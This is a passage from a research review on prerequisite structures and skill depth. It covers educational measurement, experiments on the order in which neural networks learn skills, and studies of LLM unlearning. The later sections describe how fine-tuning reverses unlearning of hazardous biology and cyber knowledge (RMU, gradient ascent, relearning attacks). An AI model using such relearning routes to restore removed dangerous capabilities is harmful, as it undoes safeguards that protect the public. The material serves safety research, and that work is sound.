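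The tolerance is necessary because students make careless mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 children get a long division question right, and 3 of those 40 get a subtraction question wrong. With a careless-error rate of 0.1, we would expect about four of the 40 to get the subtraction wrong even if all of them could subtract. Suppose the test also has an unrelated question on telling the time, which 95 of the 100 children get right. About 2 of the 40 should get it wrong, so a tolerance that accepts subtraction as a prerequisite of long division will also accept telling the time.

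Association rules, a data-mining technique that shops use to find products customers buy together, have the same problem. An analyst accepts a rule if its confidence is high enough, even if it has exceptions. Here the confidence is the share of children with the division right who also got the other question right. It is 92.5% for subtraction and about 95% for telling the time.

Comparing these figures with the rates for the whole class shows whether they are above chance. If only 60% of all the children can subtract, 92.5% is well above chance, whereas the 95% for telling the time is the same as the rate for the whole class. Even a figure above chance doesn't show that one skill requires the other, because some students may be better at everything.

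Vu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of inferring prerequisites in *A Bayesian Approach to Inferring Prerequisite Structures and Topic Difficulty*. They applied both to more than 470,000 attempts at grammar exercises by 1,639 learners of Russian in a tutoring program called Revita. The first method draws a link from topic A to topic B if a significant fraction of students do better on A than on B. The second, Grow-Shrink, finds all the topics whose results correlate with those of a given topic. It then drops those that add no information about the given topic once the others are known, and assigns each remaining link a direction.

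The first method produced a wide, dense graph with 83 topics and 173 links, while the second produced a deeper, narrower one with 80 topics and 86 links. A topic's estimated depth can therefore depend on the method as well as the subject.

To compare the graphs, Vu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each topic with a standard model from testing, called item response theory:

P(right) = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

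Here θ is the student's ability, β is the topic's difficulty, *g* is the chance of a lucky guess, and α measures how sharply the topic separates strong students from weak ones. The Bayesian part of the method gives each difficulty a range of plausible values. If prerequisites are easier than what builds on them, links should run from low β to high β. About 50% would do so if their directions were random. Among the topics with the most certain difficulties, all the links in the first graph ran from low to high, as did 52% in the second. With less certain topics included, the figures were 60% and 51%.

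This is weak evidence for the first method. It draws links from topics on which students do well to topics on which they do worse, and the difficulties come from the same answers, so the links and difficulties would agree to some extent anyway. The telling-the-time question would pass this check too. Vu and colleagues also inspected both graphs and found that the first often fitted their expectations about Russian better.

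### Finding prerequisites in texts and links

Many subjects have no large collection of students' answers, but nearly all have explanatory texts. Chen Liang and colleagues introduced reference distance, or RefD, in 2015. It relies on the idea that an article about an advanced concept refers to the basic ones more often than the reverse. In its simplest version, for two Wikipedia articles A and B,

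RefD(A, B) = (share of the pages linked from A that link to B) − (share of the pages linked from B that link to A).

If 60% of the pages linked from the article on long division (A) link to subtraction (B), and 10% of those linked from subtraction link to long division, RefD is 0.5. A value above a chosen threshold means B is probably a prerequisite of A, and a value well below zero means A is probably a prerequisite of B. A value near zero means there is probably no prerequisite relation.

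The method goes wrong when two articles refer to each other for different reasons. Aytekin and Saygın give an example in *ACE*. A description of linked lists mentions that programmers can use them to build trees, and a description of trees mentions that programmers build them with linked lists. Counting references shows that the two topics are related but not which is the prerequisite.

Graph neural networks learn from pairs that experts have already labeled. Each concept starts with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually derived from text. Each layer of the network then updates these numbers by mixing in those of neighboring concepts. Finally, a classifier takes the numbers for two concepts and predicts whether the first is a prerequisite of the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Prerequisite Relation via Global Knowledge Relation Optimization* (2025),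 put course documents into the network alongside the concepts. They also trained it to predict which documents contain which concepts and which documents depend on others. They compared its accuracy with that of RefD and of HGAPNet, an earlier graph network:

| Data | RefD | HGAPNet | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| University computer science courses | 76.2% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| LectureBank, mostly computer science lectures | 39.0% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
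| Online computer science courses | 58.7% | 87.5% | 88.0% |

Half the pairs were prerequisites, so guessing would score about 50%. RefD scored lower than that on LectureBank. The two graph networks were almost equally accurate, and the extra prediction tasks added about two percentage points on LectureBank.

A trained network is less useful for a subject in which nobody has labeled any pairs. Layoun (2024), in *Contextual Embeddings and Graph Convolutional Networks for Concept Prerequisite Learning*, tested this on data from geometry, physics, precalculus and data mining textbooks, training on three subjects and testing on the fourth. The best earlier method had struggled to beat a rule that always gives the more common answer. Layoun's graph network did better, but data mining, which shares only two concepts with the other three subjects, remained the hardest for every method.

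### How transitivity inflates the scores

Layoun also found a flaw in how researchers had been testing these methods. They usually set aside a random fifth of the labeled pairs for the test and train on the rest. But prerequisite relations are transitive, so a program can deduce some test pairs from the training pairs without knowing anything about the subject. For example, if *angle* is a prerequisite of *right angle*, and *right angle* of *right triangle*, then *angle* is a prerequisite of *right triangle*.

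On average, 54.7% of the prerequisite relations in the test set could be deduced from the training relations in this way, ranging from 43.5% in data mining to 71.0% in geometry. The share was high partly because the dataset's creators had deliberately added indirect prerequisites. Layoun wrote an algorithm that splits the data so that no test relation can be deduced from the training relations, and then retrained several models.

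The scores fell less than one might expect from the 54.7% figure. Layoun used the F-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted prerequisites that are correct) and recall (the share of true prerequisites that the method finds). The distance from a perfect score grew by 10.7% on average, so a method that had scored 90 would score about 88.9. The drop may be small partly because about 70% of the labeled pairs are not prerequisites, and the new split did not make those harder.

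Some of those pairs are also easy because they reverse a known prerequisite pair. The data includes them as negative examples, since B cannot be a prerequisite of A if A is a prerequisite of B. A program trained on the original pair can then classify the reversed one correctly by applying that rule. Layoun's algorithm does not prevent this, so even the corrected scores may be too high.

The same flaw probably affects the graph networks in the table. Zhang and colleagues added indirect prerequisites before they split the data into training and test sets, and they do not describe removing test relations that can be deduced from the training set. According to Aytekin and Saygın, the university course data originally had 1,008 prerequisite relations. Zhang and colleagues had 4,347, so about three quarters of theirs follow from the others. RefD cannot benefit from this because it needs no labeled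 pairs for training, so the graph networks' real advantage over it may be smaller than it looks.

### Combining language models with experts

No automatic method is reliable, but an expert can check the suggestions. ACE, Aytekin and Saygın's system, uses a small language model to rank the pairs of concepts an expert should see first. The expert writes a short description of each concept. ACE splits each description into ten-word pieces and measures how close each piece is in meaning to the name of every other concept. For example, a description of recurrent neural networks that mentions derivatives counts as referring to the chain rule even if it doesn't use that phrase.

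ACE adds up these similarities in each direction and ranks each pair by the larger sum. The expert then works down the list, choosing a direction or neither for each pair. ACE skips a pair if existing links already connect the two concepts, and deletes any direct link that has become redundant. The expert can stop at any time.

Aytekin and Saygın tested this on a graph of 141 concepts from Metacademy, a website for learning about machine learning. They simulated an expert who always gave the answer in the original graph. After going through half of the 9,870 pairs, the simulated expert had recovered about 90% of the direct and indirect prerequisites. A real expert makes mistakes, and Aytekin and Saygın point out that one wrong link can create many wrong indirect prerequisites. To get through half the list, a real expert would also have to judge almost 5,000 pairs, minus those that ACE can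 skip.

Language models can also classify the pairs themselves. Aytekin and Saygın tested several models on pairs of concepts from the university courses. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was correct on 87% of the prerequisites it identified (its precision) but found only 36% of the total (its recall). Giving it the beginnings of the two Wikipedia articles raised recall to 61% without lowering precision. Meta's Llama 3, without the articles, had a precision of 72% and a recall of 63%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may miss fewer prerequisites.

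### Reading depth off a graph

Once the graph exists, calculating depth is simple as long as it has no cycles. An item without prerequisites has depth 0. For any other item,

depth = 1 + the largest depth among its direct prerequisites.

A program applies this rule to each item, taking prerequisites first. It has to use the longest chain because many graphs also include indirect prerequisites as direct links. In Layoun's data, every indirect prerequisite is also a direct link, so the shortest route between any two connected concepts is a single link.

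#### How finely the items are cut

Suppose a chain has three items and therefore two links. If an analyst splits each item into two parts, the second of which requires the first, the chain has six items and five links. In general, splitting every item in a chain of *m* links into *k* successive parts gives a chain of

*k*(*m* + 1) − 1 links.

However, splitting an item into parts that do not depend on each other adds no depth. If multiplication is split into the six times table and the seven times table, and neither requires the other, long division stays at the same depth. Splitting items more finely therefore does not multiply all depths by the same factor, and it can change which of two items is deeper.

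Merging items can create a cycle. Adding whole numbers comes before multiplying them, and multiplying comes before adding fractions, because students need it to find a common denominator. If an analyst merges both kinds of adding into one item, adding and multiplying become prerequisites of each other. The analyst then has to delete one of these links, which shortens the chain from two links to one.

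Vu and colleagues grouped more than 200 grammatical constructs into just over 80 topics. They chose the topics to match what language teachers teach, which is sensible for a tutoring program, but a different grouping could have given different depths. They also removed cycles by repeatedly deleting the link with the weakest support.

#### Missing and false links

A missing link can make an item look shallower than it is. As a rough guide, if a method finds each direct link with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds a whole chain of *m* links with probability *r*^*m*. For a chain of four links, this is 66% if *r* = 0.9 and 14% if *r* = 0.61, which was GPT-4o-mini's recall with the articles. Indirect links that the method finds can bridge some of the gaps, but the estimated chain may still be too short.

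In Layoun's precalculus data, for example, 196 concepts originally had at least one prerequisite relation. After Layoun set aside a fifth of the relations for testing, an average of 182 still had one. The other 14 or so would appear to have depth 0 and be ready for anyone to learn.

False links have the opposite effect. One false link can join the end of a chain of three links to the start of a chain of four, giving the last item a depth of eight instead of four. Depth depends only on the longest chain, so the correct links around the false one do not offset the error.

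#### Alternative routes

Suppose that the deepest prerequisite on one route to graphing a line has depth 2, and the deepest on the other has depth 5. The line has depth 3 for a student who takes the first route and depth 6 for one who takes the second. The smallest possible depth is

1 + the minimum, over all routes, of the largest depth on that route.

In an ordinary graph, both routes are required, so the depth is 6 for everyone. Koppen and Doignon's questions about sets of items can distinguish the two cases, but methods that judge one pair at a time cannot. Layoun found 54 places in the four textbook subjects where separate paths lead from one concept to another. In precalculus, one path from *number* to *rational root theorem* goes through *polynomial* and another through *rational number*. The graph alone does not show whether a student needs both paths or only one.

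### Do the estimated relations predict learning?

Agreement with experts shows that a method reproduces what teachers believe. A stronger test is whether the relations help to predict something about students.

Chen and colleagues used prerequisites to predict whether students would answer their next question correctly. They started from deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network estimates what a student knows from earlier answers. They added a training term that rewards the network for rating a student's mastery of a prerequisite above that of the concept that builds on it. On data from about 9,100 students, predictions improved by roughly 10% on average over ordinary deep knowledge tracing. The new network differed in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prerequisites. But its predictions also improved as the researchers supplied more of the prerequisites,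 from 20% to all of them, which suggests that the prerequisites contributed. They may still have helped mainly by indicating which concepts are easier.

Aytekin and Saygın tested whether students who know one concept do better on another. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts from the records of an online platform for secondary school mathematics. For each pair, they compared students who had shown that they knew concept A with students who had practiced only concept B. The students who knew A did better on B in 88 of the 100 pairs that ACE's scoring method rated most likely to be prerequisites, and in 64 of the 100 it rated least likely.

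The 64 cases suggest that the students who knew A were stronger or more practiced in general, so only the difference between 64 and 88 can support the scores. Even that difference may have another explanation, since the scores measure similarity of meaning, and practice on a similar topic could help whether or not that topic is a prerequisite. The groups were also small, averaging 16 students who knew A and 27 who did not. Aytekin and Saygın describe the result as a correlation and call for data that would allow better-matched groups.

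None of these tests measured how fast anyone learned. Chen and colleagues predicted individual answers, and Aytekin and Saygın compared success rates without counting how much practice the students needed. A researcher who uses such a graph to predict how much training a model needs to relearn a capability must therefore assume that relations that predict success also predict the training needed to achieve it. The chemistry course gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because better preparation in mathematics hardly changed the learning rate there.

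## Experiments on whether neural networks learn in prerequisite order

Researchers can test a prerequisite more directly on a neural network than on a student, by training one network on a skill together with its supposed prerequisite and another on the skill alone, then comparing how much training each needs to learn the skill. Such experiments show that some skills depend on others, though not always on the ones a teacher would expect. Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks.

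### A skill that networks could not learn alone

The clearest case comes from *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which studies when a network can be trained to be good at only one thing. The network receives a string of 64 zeros and ones, plus four extra bits that indicate which task to do. In each of four simple tasks, it must determine whether the number of ones at four particular positions is odd or even. It must learn which positions matter from the correct answers alone. When all four extra bits are on, the network must do a composite task, which is to determine whether the number of ones at all 16 positions is odd or even.

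The simple answers determine the composite one. For example, if the four counts are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on only composite examples, and none learned the task within two billion.

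The composite task is so hard because a network that has found only some of the 16 positions, even 15 of them, predicts the answer no better than a coin flip. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues think that the successful networks computed the simple answers in their first layer and combined them in their second.

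Networks with only one hidden layer are less able to do this. They learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. They still did better than the networks that saw only composite examples, so the simple tasks must also have helped in some other way.

This is strong evidence that missing prerequisites can make a skill practically unlearnable, even with plenty of examples of that skill. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text. Partial knowledge, such as familiarity with a subject's vocabulary, also helps a model predict most text.

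### Skills that share neurons

Michaud and colleagues also tried to remove a skill after training. They taught networks two families of skills, each with three simple tasks and a composite task. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the first composite task recoverable. If each family had its own neurons, this would have destroyed the second family's skills. But in many networks, a little more training brought back part of the second composite task. That training was too short to teach the task from scratch, so some of the skill must have survived the deletions.

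The overlap between the skills varied with the random starting weights. The researchers could remove the second family permanently if they first gave the network extra training with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons.

They found a similar overlap in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, when they tried to cut it down to a model for Python code. After some retraining, the model did about as well whether they had deleted parts at random or deleted the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. So an item in a prerequisite graph may not correspond to a separate part of a network, which makes it hard to remove one item after training without damaging its neighbors.

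### Measuring a prerequisite by the training it saves

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a language model trained on an equal mix of A and B needs no more examples in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. This test is demanding because each example of A replaces an example of B.

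This definition of a prerequisite is less strict about order than the one in a knowledge space, where nobody can master B without A. Here, A only has to reduce the training needed to learn B, and two skills can be prerequisites of each other. Because the definition concerns the amount of training, it is better suited to forecasting how much training it takes to relearn a skill.

One test used logic puzzles such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", in which the model must give a variable's value. A model with 125 million parameters learned to give the value of the third variable in the chain in 35.9% fewer training steps when it also practiced on the first two. In another test, a model learned to write questions about Spanish texts. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the examples with English question writing and with question answering in both languages, the model's loss on Spanish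 question writing was 4.1% lower than when it trained on that task alone.

Testing every pair of the 37 algebra topics in Doignon and Falmagne's example would take 703 training runs, one for each topic and one for each pair. A faster approximation trains on each skill once.

The graph of which skills help which others depends heavily on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen, Roberts and colleagues found 97.4% of all possible links when they divided a set of instructions by type, 42.7% when they divided a large set of language tasks by category, and 3.9% when they divided a collection of legal texts by source. If nearly every skill helps every other, the graph does not show which missing skill would matter most, and prerequisite depth has no clear meaning.

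Developers have since looked for ways to order training data that take less work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary. It left out code and mathematics after finding that vocabulary was a poor guide to their difficulty.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, divided reasoning over long documents into five skills, ranked from simple retrieval up to calculation. To test whether the skills depend on one another, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out the data for a different skill each time. Leaving out the logic data lowered the calculation score by 12.3 points, while leaving out the calculation data lowered the logic score by only 6.0. This fits their ranking, in which calculation builds on logic.

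Another result does not fit the researchers' ranking of skills. Leaving out practice in combining several sources lowered the scores for every skill, including a 10.6-point drop for ignoring distractions, which they rank as simpler. The study is weak evidence about prerequisites in any case, because it used about 4,000 examples to sharpen skills the model already had from pretraining, and the researchers ran these comparisons on only one model.

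### Learning addition from the wrong end

People usually add 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 by starting with the ones digits, because each column can produce a carry that the next column needs. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a million sums like this one. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones. The order was the same even when the researchers wrote the answers backwards, which should have made it easier to start with the ones.

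The researchers then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The answers were still written backwards, so the random digit came last and the networks could have learned the other digits without it. But after 400,000 training steps, their error rate on most of the other digits was about 90%, which is no better than guessing. So learning the lower digits depended on learning the higher ones, the reverse of the human order.

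Zhao and colleagues argue that networks first learn whatever they can predict from simple correlations in the data, and that this makes further skills learnable. The arithmetic supports this, since a network can estimate the total, and so the thousands digit, from the first digit of each number alone. It can't estimate the ones digit in a similar way, because knowing three of the four final digits doesn't narrow down the last digit of the sum, just as knowing 15 of the 16 positions doesn't help in the composite task.

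Multiplying a long number by a single digit is different because the last digit of the answer depends on only two input digits. On this task, the networks learned the answer's digits from both ends at once.

In an earlier experiment by Chen, Roberts and colleagues on three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practiced the tens digit, although nobody needs the tens digit to work out the ones. A teacher's prerequisite graph would instead make the ones digit a prerequisite for the tens digit.

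### The order of skills in pretraining

Large language models train on text in no set order, so any order in which they acquire skills comes from the learning itself and from how common each kind of text is. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of open models saved at different points in pretraining. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They were given 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with writing in capitals.

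The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed level, such as 80%. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying text came first, and arithmetic with several steps was among the last. The correlation fell to about 0.5 when the researchers set the level as a share of each model's best score, so the finding depends on how they define mastery.

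In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task came no earlier than either of its parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involve picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

This is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. The saved copies were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a composite that appeared in the same copy as its parts counted as in the right order. A composite is also harder than its parts because the model has to get every step right, so it would tend to come later even if learning the parts didn't speed it up.

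A comparison with a school curriculum tests more directly whether a human prerequisite graph fits the way models learn. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) provides test problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. According to Liu and colleagues, a later version found that the order in which models learn these skills correlates with the curriculum, even though the training text was in random order.

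The models' accuracy only roughly follows grade order. The fully trained models that Mishra and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 91% on first-grade problems and 38% on eighth-grade ones, but they did much better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fifth-grade ones (59%). Not every sixth-grade skill builds on fifth-grade ones, so this does not mean that the models skipped a prerequisite.

Some training that helps a language model would not appear in any human curriculum. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic formal logic. They then discarded what it had learned about individual symbols and trained it on ordinary English. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 elementary language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model that had not been trained on logic needed.

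After about 100 billion tokens, the model trained early on symbols scored 87.4% on these tasks and the other model scored 77.3%. Their ability to predict general text differed by only about 1%, so models with similar loss on held-out text can differ greatly in skills. The comparison somewhat favors early training on symbols, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with such training reached 80%. Children learn to speak without studying formal logic, so a prerequisite graph drawn for people would not include a link from formal logic to language.

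### Hard questions without the simpler ones

If models needed the same prerequisites as people, a model that can answer a hard question would usually be able to answer the simpler questions it builds on. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with DepthQA, a set of questions built from 91 hard ones about college mathematics and science. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, broke these down into 359 questions about applying procedures, and broke those down into 1,121 questions about basic facts and concepts.

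GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers of eight models from 1 to 5. A backward gap occurs when a model scores worse on a simpler question than on the harder ones that build on it:

backward gap = max(0, (average score on the harder questions − score on the simpler question) / 4).

A forward gap is the reverse, a worse score on the harder question. Ko and colleagues counted only cases where the average in the formula was above 4, to exclude those where a model did badly on everything.

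The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 had forward gaps on 41.44% of the questions and backward gaps on 23.32%. The backward gaps were larger on average, at about 1.3 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.9 for the forward gaps. The 70-billion-weight version had smaller gaps in both directions.

In one case, two models could explain why a certain way of writing numbers matters in the mathematics of tangles but could not describe how to construct the tangle for a given number. Ko and colleagues suggest that models can memorize verbal explanations more easily than procedures whose details change from case to case.

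The 23.32% probably overstates how often models skip a prerequisite. Even a small difference between two grades counts as a gap, and some of these differences must be grading noise. The simpler questions may not be real prerequisites, since nobody checked whether people need them to answer the harder ones. A model that fails a simple question now may also have used that knowledge earlier to learn the harder material. The models are from 2024 or before, and since larger models had smaller gaps, current ones may have fewer.

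### What this means for borrowing a human graph

These results may mean that networks have different prerequisites from people. The experiments on parity and addition support this reading best, because the researchers changed the training data and the skill then failed to appear. On this reading, a graph of human prerequisites would have some links missing and others pointing the wrong way, but researchers could measure the right graph on networks. They might not have to repeat the measurements for every model, since Liu and colleagues found a similar learning order across models. But measuring which skills speed up the learning of a target skill requires training a model on the target, which is a serious drawback when the target is dangerous.

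Alternatively, models may reach advanced answers by routes that skip human prerequisites, for example by memorizing an explanation. The backward gaps in DepthQA give some evidence for this, though the test covered only models that had finished training. A human prerequisite graph that omits some of these routes would wrongly predict slow relearning, as in the example of graphing a line. A developer who relied on the graph could publish the weights of a model that is less safe than predicted.

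Both may be true, but of different capabilities. Parity and the ones digit of a sum are unusual because partial knowledge doesn't help at all, so there is no shortcut to the answer. Shortcuts are more likely where partial knowledge does help, as in most text. A human prerequisite graph is therefore most likely to work for skills that use the exact result of an earlier step, as long division uses subtraction.

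## Unlearning experiments: hidden knowledge and diagnosis concept by concept

Much of the published evidence on relearning comes from unlearning, because changing an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one on filtered text. Unlearned models are a poor guide to how filtered models behave, since their weights usually still contain the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They are relevant here because researchers have used them to develop tests for hidden knowledge, and one group has applied diagnostic models from educational measurement to them.

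### How gradient ascent and RMU suppress knowledge

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on target text instead of lowering it, soon ruins a model's other abilities. Researchers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on other text and minimize

−(loss on target text) + α × (loss on other text),

where α controls how strongly the training protects the model's other abilities.

The loss on target text has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can make a model predict that text much worse than chance. Lee, Foote and colleagues used the method to suppress Korean in a small model that had learned both English and Korean. The loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. To reach 35, a model must give the correct tokens far less probability than chance, for example by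 giving almost none to any Korean character. It can do that and still keep nearly everything it learned about Korean in its weights.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its output. For each token *t*, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *h*(*t*), which the next layer uses. RMU picks a random direction *u* and a size *c*, then trains a few layers to minimize

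‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² on target text + α ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² on other text,

where *h*₀(*t*) is the activity of the original model. The first term pulls the activity for every target token toward the same meaningless list of numbers. Later layers then have little to work with, even if they still encode the knowledge. The second term keeps the activity on other text close to what it was.

### Why the effects fade so quickly

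According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU suppresses. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU lowered the open model Zephyr's score in the target domain almost to the level of guessing, but the model then regained 28 percentage points.

A rise like this can be misleading if the unlearning broke the whole model. After gradient ascent, Zephyr regained 17 points in the target domain, but its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26% to 55%. At least part of the 17-point gain probably came from Zephyr recovering its ability to answer questions of any kind.

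Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that damage to shared knowledge explains most fast recovery. A model could become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it lost the fact itself or, for example, because it lost the meaning of "capital". When they made a small model unlearn this sentence, the change to its weights weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, but the fact that salt contains sodium only 10% as strongly. Unlearning facts about dangerous biology probably damages ordinary biological concepts in the same way. Training on almost any biology text can then repair those concepts and make the dangerous facts usable again.

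To test this, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and fine-tuned the model after each run. They recorded when the model's loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning could reverse only the unlearning that came after this point. This fits their explanation well, but they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They split a model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each one. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Unlearning mostly changes these few directions, and fine-tuning reverses the changes there first. Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive that after *T* steps of fine-tuning, the share of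 the change that has been undone in direction *k* is about

1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has undone 90% of the change in the first, it has undone only about 2% in the second.

If these explanations are right, an unlearned model can be in a state that a knowledge space does not allow. It can no longer use some general concepts, but its weights still hold specific facts that build on them. Once fine-tuning restores the concepts, the model does not have to relearn the facts. A prediction that counted every missing item as something to learn would greatly overestimate how much training the model needs.

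### Testing whether facts are hidden

Deeb and Roger built their 2024 test, which fine-tunes a model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether others return, from sets of 785 multiple-choice questions. One set asked for the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from WMDP after they had removed questions that overlapped. They fine-tuned on 628 questions, going through them at most six times, and tested on the other 157. Their recovery figure is

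(accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning).

The minimum of 88% reported earlier applies to RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on other text. Recovery was often high even when unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities.

To check that learning some facts doesn't help with the others, Deeb and Roger used birth years assigned at random to invented people. A model that had not seen any of these birth years before fine-tuning reached at most 31% accuracy afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

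They also fine-tuned a model on these birth years and then made it unlearn them. This time recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Testing on facts that a model has only just been taught may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

The test has two important limits. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that fine-tuning on some facts would not bring back the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into independent parts.

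Newer methods do much better on this test. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, identifies the patterns of activity that are common to many texts and leaves them out of each unlearning update. Xiao, Xu and colleagues added a related step, which they call minor component unlearning (MCU), to the quantity that the unlearning minimizes. They compared the methods on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, using biology questions from WMDP:

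| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning on other facts | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With both new methods, accuracy after fine-tuning was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. So Deeb and Roger's 88% figure no longer applies to the best available methods.

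The exact figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Sondej and Yang used only 112 biology questions for their main results and tested recovery on a fifth of them, or about 22. Xiao, Xu and colleagues filtered the questions in the same way, so their test was probably about as small. When they had MCU leave out two directions instead of eight, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 26.4% to 36.7%.

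These methods also remove a list of specific facts, not a whole subject. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and computer security would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Each fact takes less than three seconds of processor time, but somebody would have to write the list, and publishing it would be hazardous. They also expect their approach to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the patterns behind them are common across many texts, which is another reason to treat tendencies separately from knowledge.

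Fine-tuning on other facts reveals hidden knowledge, but it does not measure how much training a model needs to relearn missing facts when the data include them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers that case. Models relearned the removed facts rapidly after gradient ascent and more slowly after a newer method, while a model retrained from scratch without the facts learned them most slowly.

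A low score right after unlearning also does not indicate how long the effect will last. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) matched several methods so that each left a model with about 40% accuracy on WMDP. After brief fine-tuning on the target domain, the models' scores diverged. Even the best method showed "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

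Lee, Foote and colleagues instead discarded the old weights. They first unlearned the target domain with an ordinary method. Then they trained a network with random starting weights to give the same next-token probabilities as the unlearned model, a process called distillation. The unlearned model's output on Korean text contains little usable information about Korean, so the new network can learn little Korean from it.

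Each model got 500 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for multiplication and division. The models that had only gone through unlearning recovered quickly. The distilled models recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material learned it.

Distillation worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division. A method that trains the model toward random guessing on the target did better, with 80% and 1%. The network distilled from the RMU model also relearned faster than the one distilled from the other model.

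Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. The new starting weights are

(1 − α) × (weights after unlearning) + αβ × (random noise),

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the weights stay as they were, and with α = β = 1, the network starts afresh. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a filtered model for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

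The results on WMDP were weaker. With Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%. Several other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little after the damage, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

The experiments do not test prerequisites, because all the arithmetic models could already add and subtract. The multiplication problems also used only numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could memorize all 400 products without using addition.

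### Diagnosing a model like a student

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies cognitive diagnosis, the family of educational models that includes DINA, to find out which parts of a subject a language model has kept after unlearning. The framework is called UNCD.

The target domain was knowledge about cyberattacks, which a public catalogue divides into more than a dozen areas. GPT-4o wrote about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on it, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. Another 2,000 questions covered harmless subjects such as data structures and operating systems. A Q-matrix recorded which concepts each question required. Easy questions required one concept each, and hard ones required about two on average.

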